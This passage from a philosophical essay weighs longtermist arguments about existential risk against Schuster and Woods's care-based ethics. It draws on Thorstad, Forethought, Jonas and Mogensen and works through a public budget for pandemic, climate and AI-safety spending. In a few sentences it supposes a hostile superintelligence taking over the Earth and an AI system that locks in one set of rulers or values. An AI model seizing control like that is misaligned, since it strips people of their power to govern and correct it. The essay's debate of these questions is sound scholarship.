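| 2% | 0.1*v* | 5*v* | 495*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 50*v* | 49,950*v* |

Growth can make the value enormous, but only if the risk is already low. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century doesn't help the pessimist much either, since with constant value and a 20 per cent risk per century it would gain only five-ninths of *v*.

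Ignoring other dangers also makes work on any single danger look more cost-effective than it is. Thorstad examines a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of biological catastrophe by a relative 1 per cent. On their most favourable model, the programme saves a year of life for between about 13 cents and $5. Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century and assumes that the programme helps only in our own century. The cost per year of life then rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

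Bostrom's population figure may also be much too high. Thorstad reports a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that if birth rates worldwide settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. A 10⁻⁸ chance of saving them all is worth an expected 200 to 300 lives. Nobody can forecast birth rates over thousands of years with much confidence, but assuming that the population will stay at the maximum the Earth can support is no safer.

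One way to get the huge numbers back is to assume that the future will contain vast numbers of computer minds. Thorstad notes that people could program such minds to want to expand, which would make them more likely than humans to fill the available space. This assumption would bring back the transhumanism that Schuster and Woods criticize.

### If the danger passes

Longtermists have a good reply to Thorstad's simple model, which is that the risk may be high now and much lower later. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous stage the "time of perils", when a civilization has learned how to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned how to avoid doing so. If humanity can get through that stage, it may have a very long future, and our century matters a great deal.

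Thorstad agrees that this could restore very large values. If the risk is 20 per cent in each of two centuries and 0.1 per cent in every later century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16*v*, or 160 times as much as in the simple model. (His paper gives 160*v*, but that figure is for a later risk of 0.01 per cent.) The gain falls to 2.8*v* if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and back to 0.1*v* if it lasts fifty. Similarly, a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of death on each day of a weekend should try hard to survive until Monday, but someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

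Thorstad doubts that we have good grounds for expecting a short dangerous period followed by a very safe one. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but he doesn't explain how this would make risks fall so far. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad answers that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas most pessimists worry about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could be used to push one towards it.

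Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 this century, against one in six for existential risk as a whole. A Mars colony might not stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under the control of a single system that manages every risk. This is a serious gap because his own formulas give the largest values when the dangerous period is short, which it could be if superintelligence comes soon and works as its makers hope. But a system strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also make one set of rulers or values permanent, and that future might be safe but much worse than it could have been.

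### Is survival enough?

Under Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, that kind of loss counts only if it is drastic. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, rejects the rule for this reason while accepting strong longtermism. This argument is also independent of Woods.

The paper gives the example of governments that must decide whether to form a strong world government, because terrorists could use new bioweapons to kill everyone. The new government would lower this century's extinction risk from 1 per cent to zero. It would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would permanently make civilization 5 per cent less valuable. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives under the present system, the choice is:

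- without a world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- with a world government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

Maxipok recommends the world government, although its expected value is lower.

The rule would be safer if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Forethought's paper calls this assumption "Dichotomy". Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply in this way, and he has suggested that any good enough civilization might improve until it approached the best one. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is right and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it.

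Perhaps there is a limit to how good a future can be, and a hundred billion happy people would already come close to it. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are. Or perhaps the best use of energy and matter is thousands of times better than any ordinary use. The paper leaves that question open, but points out that different groups might control different parts of space. If half of them used their share well, the result would lie somewhere in the middle.

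The paper therefore recommends work on decisions that could become permanent this century, such as who controls advanced AI, what rights digital minds should have, and how people divide resources in space. Governments could, for example, write treaties that expire unless renewed. Schuster and Woods would probably welcome the attention to power, and they also oppose making permanent choices on behalf of later generations. But the paper keeps the cosmic timescale and calls for longtermists to influence more of what happens over it.

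A defender of maxipok can reply that Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, which can't be false. One bad result doesn't refute such a rule. It should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other rule. Forethought's paper tests a much stronger claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is nearly the best overall will also be close to the best at reducing existential risk.

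That defence of the rule is fair, but it is weaker than Bostrom's position in 2003, when he told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". A rule of thumb has exceptions, and a proposal for a permanent world government seems like a good case to check for one. In other cases maxipok has a practical advantage over the alternatives, because rival governments may be able to agree not to end the world long before they agree on which values, if any, should last forever.

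## What would they put in place of maximising future value?

Schuster and Woods want to stop maximising altogether. They would begin ethics with bodies that fall ill, get hurt and die, and need other bodies to survive. They take this starting point from existential thought, a philosophical tradition that doesn't begin from God, nature or abstract principles.

### Starting from care

As *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* presents it, the tradition holds that an outside observer can never fully describe what a life is like for the person living it. A doctor may describe a dying patient's condition perfectly and still leave out what the patient has to face. Schuster and Woods take from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger the idea that people are already involved in a world that matters to them, among other people, rather than beginning as detached minds who later become interested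 in things. Heidegger called this condition care. Someone can neglect other people but can't choose to have no connection with them.

Heidegger is an awkward ally because he supported Nazism. Schuster and Woods also complain that his human being has no race, sex or parents and "doesn't eat". They prefer Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, who wrote about what it is like to live with a particular sex or race. This takes them from the fragility all humans share to politics, because societies expose some people to much more danger than others. They conclude that reducing existential risk makes sense "only in confronting concrete situations of suffering", such as colonialism and economic oppression. "Only" is too strong, because deflecting an asteroid would make sense even in a perfectly just society.

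Schuster and Woods don't assume that care is always good. They quote the theorist María Puig de la Bellacasa, who warns that care can also oppress, and that living beings' need for it makes it an easy means of control. She recommends finding the "right distance". A government that watched everyone to keep them safe could call that care, so Schuster and Woods also need the idea of consent to tell protection from control.

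A review in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective calls Schuster and Woods's use of existentialism against Bostrom "fruitful", but treats the shared word "existential" as a coincidence. If the review is right, their complaint that nobody in the field discusses the word's history is much weaker, because Bostrom could rename his subject "species risk" without changing any of his arguments. The case for existentialism then depends on whether it gives a better account of what we should protect.

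### A duty to keep duties possible

The best account of what to protect comes from Hans Jonas, a Jewish philosopher who had studied with Heidegger. Schuster and Woods rely mainly on his book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. Jonas argues that earlier moral philosophers took the human condition as fixed and assumed that people's actions, and so their responsibilities, did not reach far. Nuclear weapons, environmental destruction and genetic engineering made both assumptions false. People can now ruin or remake the conditions of human life, so they are responsible for those conditions. One of his new imperatives is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."

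This rests on the claim that evolution has produced beings who can take responsibility for things. Jonas thinks this gives humans a duty to keep responsibility itself in existence by making sure there will still be someone who can have duties.

Jonas also has to assume that responsibility is worth having, because evolution gave humans a capacity for cruelty too, and nobody has a duty to preserve that. Most people would grant the assumption. Responsibility is then something of value, as happiness is for Bostrom, but the duty to preserve it doesn't grow with the population. A world of ten million responsible people would fulfil that duty as well as a world of ten billion.

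For the same reason, Jonas thinks we owe later generations a world with people in it, but have no duty to maximise anything or to reach utopia. Schuster and Woods add that, on his argument, we must not make permanent decisions about the human condition for those generations. That is a reason to prefer a law that people can repeal to a change in human biology that they can't undo. It can't mean leaving every option open, since even refusing to build something closes off some futures.

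Jonas, like Bostrom, wants to protect more than survival. He asks for a future humanity "worthy of the human name", so his standard also depends on a view of what a good future is. Suppose an AI keeps everyone healthy and happy and makes every serious decision for them. Bostrom would judge this future by how good those lives were and what else the civilisation could become. Jonas would have to call it a failure however happy people were, because nobody would be responsible for anything serious.

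Brassier, the philosopher of extinction, supports a left-wing version of the project that Jonas resists, in which people use technology to remake themselves for the sake of justice. He asks what is "reasonable about accepting birth, suffering, and death" as given. Schuster and Woods reply that nobody is obliged to become more rational by technical means, and that tools powerful enough to remake humanity could escape its control. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that a safe, reversible treatment for ageing, open to everyone, would be wrong. They also don't rule out all advanced technology, since they say that people might welcome living with "some kinds of superintelligence".

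They suggest that political theory might do better with middle-length periods, such as 100,000 years, than with Jonas's aim of a habitable world "through all future time". They take the figure from *Into Eternity*, Michael Madsen's documentary about a Finnish store for nuclear waste, and admit that such a period is arbitrary. They argue that people can plan to care for one another over shorter periods but can only speculate about deep time. But 100,000 years is about 4,000 generations. Engineers can try to keep waste sealed for that long, but it is hard to think of much else that anyone could plan.

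### Sharing the planet

The duties Jonas describes extend to animals, and Deborah Bird Rose goes further by making other species part of the human condition. Her 2011 book *Wild Dog Dreaming* draws on reconciliation between Indigenous people and settlers in Australia. Her "ecological existentialism" keeps the existentialist idea that humans have no destiny and nobody coming to rescue them, but drops the idea that each person faces this alone. For Rose, people live in particular places, entangled with other species, and what it means to be human keeps changing through those relations. Schuster and Woods like that this way of living is available now and doesn't depend on a trillion-dollar industry.

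They draw from these writers a politics based on consent, participation and sharing the benefits and burdens of living on one planet. In his CAPAS essay, Schuster calls for renewable energy, more bicycles and fresh water for all, and says that giving people time to participate and "not be exhausted" will make the world safer. On The Good Robot, he argued that AI will go well if people give as much attention to consultation and consent as to the machines. Woods thinks good technology should reduce inequality and learn from the life around us. He admitted that looking to nature can become romantic, since nature isn't always good.

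They contrast this with two proposals for making people less dangerous. Bostrom and others have suggested pervasive surveillance, perhaps under a benevolent authoritarian government, to stop anyone who wants to destroy the world. Schuster and Woods answer that no such system would stop everyone, and that it would create existential risks of its own. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have proposed using biomedical means to make people, especially men, behave better. Schuster and Woods call this a top-down "techno-fix" that avoids the slower feminist work of achieving justice between the sexes.

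Schuster and Woods think the only real way to reduce existential risk may be to convince everyone to share the planet. But persuasion won't reach everyone, and one person with a dangerous enough virus could cause a catastrophe. They can fairly reply that a more equal world would probably contain fewer people who want to destroy it, and that if persuasion fails, it doesn't leave a police state behind. Their principles still seem to allow some monitoring. For example, voters could agree to have companies check orders for synthetic DNA. Schuster and Woods accept that worldwide cooperation might need a kind of planetary government, whose form people "still have to invent".

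### Dividing a budget

Suppose a public fund has $100 million to divide between pandemic defence, climate adaptation and AI safety. A maximiser might start with the estimates in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from climate change.

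If a million dollars removed the same fraction of each risk, it would do 100 times as much good against AI as against climate change, and three times as much as against pandemics. A maximiser would spend everything on AI until extra money there became much less effective. Ord thinks climate change is much more likely to cause disasters short of an existential catastrophe, and that these could leave humanity more exposed to other dangers. That gives a maximiser some reason to spend on the climate, but mainly to prevent other catastrophes.

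Under Schuster and Woods's principles, climate adaptation would get money for its own sake, because heat and floods already hurt people, often those who did least to cause them. The people of a flooded town would help decide whether to build a wall or move. Pandemic money would go to clinics and to vaccines that everyone could get before mass surveillance. AI money would help the public refuse or reverse AI systems, and wouldn't pay for a race to build a friendly superintelligence first.

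So the principles settle quite a lot about how to spend money within each field, but not how much each field should get. Suppose $10 million is left. Spending it on adaptation would certainly prevent 5,000 deaths. Spending it on pandemic defence would lower the chance of a plague that kills all 8 billion people by one in a million, which prevents 8,000 deaths in expectation. Schuster and Woods accept calculation as a tool for assessing risks, so they could accept both figures. But they give no rule for weighing saving some people for certain against a small chance of preventing everyone's death. Their concern for people who already carry unfair burdens favours adaptation, while Jonas's imperative favours pandemic defence.

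The middle-length timescale adds little either. A span of 100,000 years still has room for 10¹² lives, so anyone who multiplied would value a one-in-a-million cut in existential risk at a million lives. The refusal to maximise is what keeps the whole budget from being spent on the future.

They could answer that the people affected should decide. Parliaments set budgets without a formula, and a fair procedure may be better than a precise but dubious number. But a pandemic affects everyone, including people not yet born, who can't take part. A citizen who has to vote on the last $10 million also still needs some reason to vote one way or the other.

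Bould's review "Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, Calamity theory" (*American Literary History*, 2023) opens with melting ice, depleted soil and the observation that governments spend far more on borders and armies than on climate change. That disparity is a good reason to ask who fixed the budget at $100 million. But someone would still have to decide how to divide a larger budget.

### Are utilitarians self-interested?

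Schuster and Woods say that utilitarianism "roots value in autonomous self-interested subjects", but this misdescribes the standard form of the theory. Someone choosing between a $1,000 holiday and a $1,000 treatment for a stranger would have to pay for the treatment if it would do more good. Critics more often complain that utilitarianism is too demanding and gives no special weight to people's own projects or families. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, assumes that the good reflects "no particular individual's perspective on the world", and total utilitarians like Bostrom share that assumption.

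The claim probably confuses the utilitarian view that value lies in the well-being of individuals with the view that those individuals are selfish, or that anyone should act selfishly. Bostrom comes closer to the description in his paper on the timing of superintelligence, where he considers only the interests of people alive today.

Schuster and Woods could make a better objection without calling anyone selfish. Utilitarians value a friendship or a community's tie to a river only for its effect on individual well-being. Someone who starts from care may think that such relationships matter in themselves, and that two strangers with the same total well-being wouldn't replace them.

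### Extinction without utilitarianism

Concern about extinction doesn't depend on utilitarianism, and Ord gives several reasons for it that don't involve adding up lives. Past generations made sacrifices to build up the knowledge and wealth we enjoy, and we may owe it to them to pass these on. Humanity as a whole can be reckless or prudent, as a person can. And we may be the only rational beings in the universe. Jonas's duty to keep responsibility alive is easily compatible with these reasons.

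However, not all non-utilitarian duties favour survival. The Notre Dame review gives the example of an asteroid that will destroy all life unless we deflect it. If we do, we are in a way causally responsible for the lives that follow, some of them too miserable to be worth living. People who believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it might therefore hesitate to deflect it. I doubt that many would, since the same reasoning counts against a doctor saving a young woman whose grandchildren may be unhappy.

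Justice raises a harder problem for Schuster and Woods. As Mogensen points out, more injustices are bound to happen if people continue to be born. If justice consists only in preventing injustice, the surest way to achieve it is for no more people to be born. Concern for other species can lead to the same conclusion. Mogensen cites the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who wrote that the community of living things would probably greet our extinction with "Good riddance!" An ethics of justice and ecology therefore needs a further reason for humans to survive. Jonas offers one if, as far as we know, only humans can take responsibility for other species, though humans are also the species most likely to wipe the others out.

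The philosopher Johann Frick gives a reason close to Jonas's. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he explores the idea that humanity is valuable in itself and that the right response is to help it continue. This explains why someone might want humanity to last without wanting as many people as possible. Fanciullo notes that Frick allows for exceptions, because future lives might be very bad. Mogensen has a deeper doubt about whether a species capable of great evil deserves to be preserved for its own sake. Robert Nozick thought that after the Holocaust the end of humanity would no longer be "a special tragedy". Jonas, who also wrote in the aftermath of the war, concluded that we must protect the human capacity for responsibility.

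Achievement in art or science could be another reason for humanity to continue, but Mogensen thinks it more plausible to average such achievements than to add them up. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career would arguably have been greater if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. A longer human history might likewise be worse if later generations achieved less.

People who think that extra happy lives make the world neither better nor worse also face a logical difficulty. Suppose that Afryea lives alone with a well-being of 5. In a second outcome she has 6, and another person, Beom-seok, exists with 1. This looks like an improvement, because she gains and his existence is neutral. In a third outcome both have 5. That is better than the second, since the total is higher and they are equal. But it isn't better than the first, because it only adds a happy person. So the second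 outcome, which is worse than the third, can't be better than the first either. This means that adding Beom-seok cancels Afryea's gain, even though his existence was supposed to be neutral.

Mogensen warns that the value of humanity's survival could disappear in the same way, cancelled by the many neutral lives it brings. Jonas can avoid this because he asserts a duty to keep humanity going and doesn't have to show that the resulting world is better. But because that duty doesn't rank outcomes, the people dividing the $100 million can't use it to decide how much flood protection to give up for humanity's survival.
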